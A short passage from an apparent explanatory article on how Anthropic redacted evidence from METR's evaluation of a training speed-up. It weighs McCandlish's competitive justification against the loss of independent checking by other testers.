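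The public may learn much less than the evaluators do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He has a point, since publishing a cheap training method would spread the gain that evaluators worry about. But the redactions prevent other testers from checking METR's estimate, and prevent Tern's developer from using Anthropic's data to learn how often such gains arrive.
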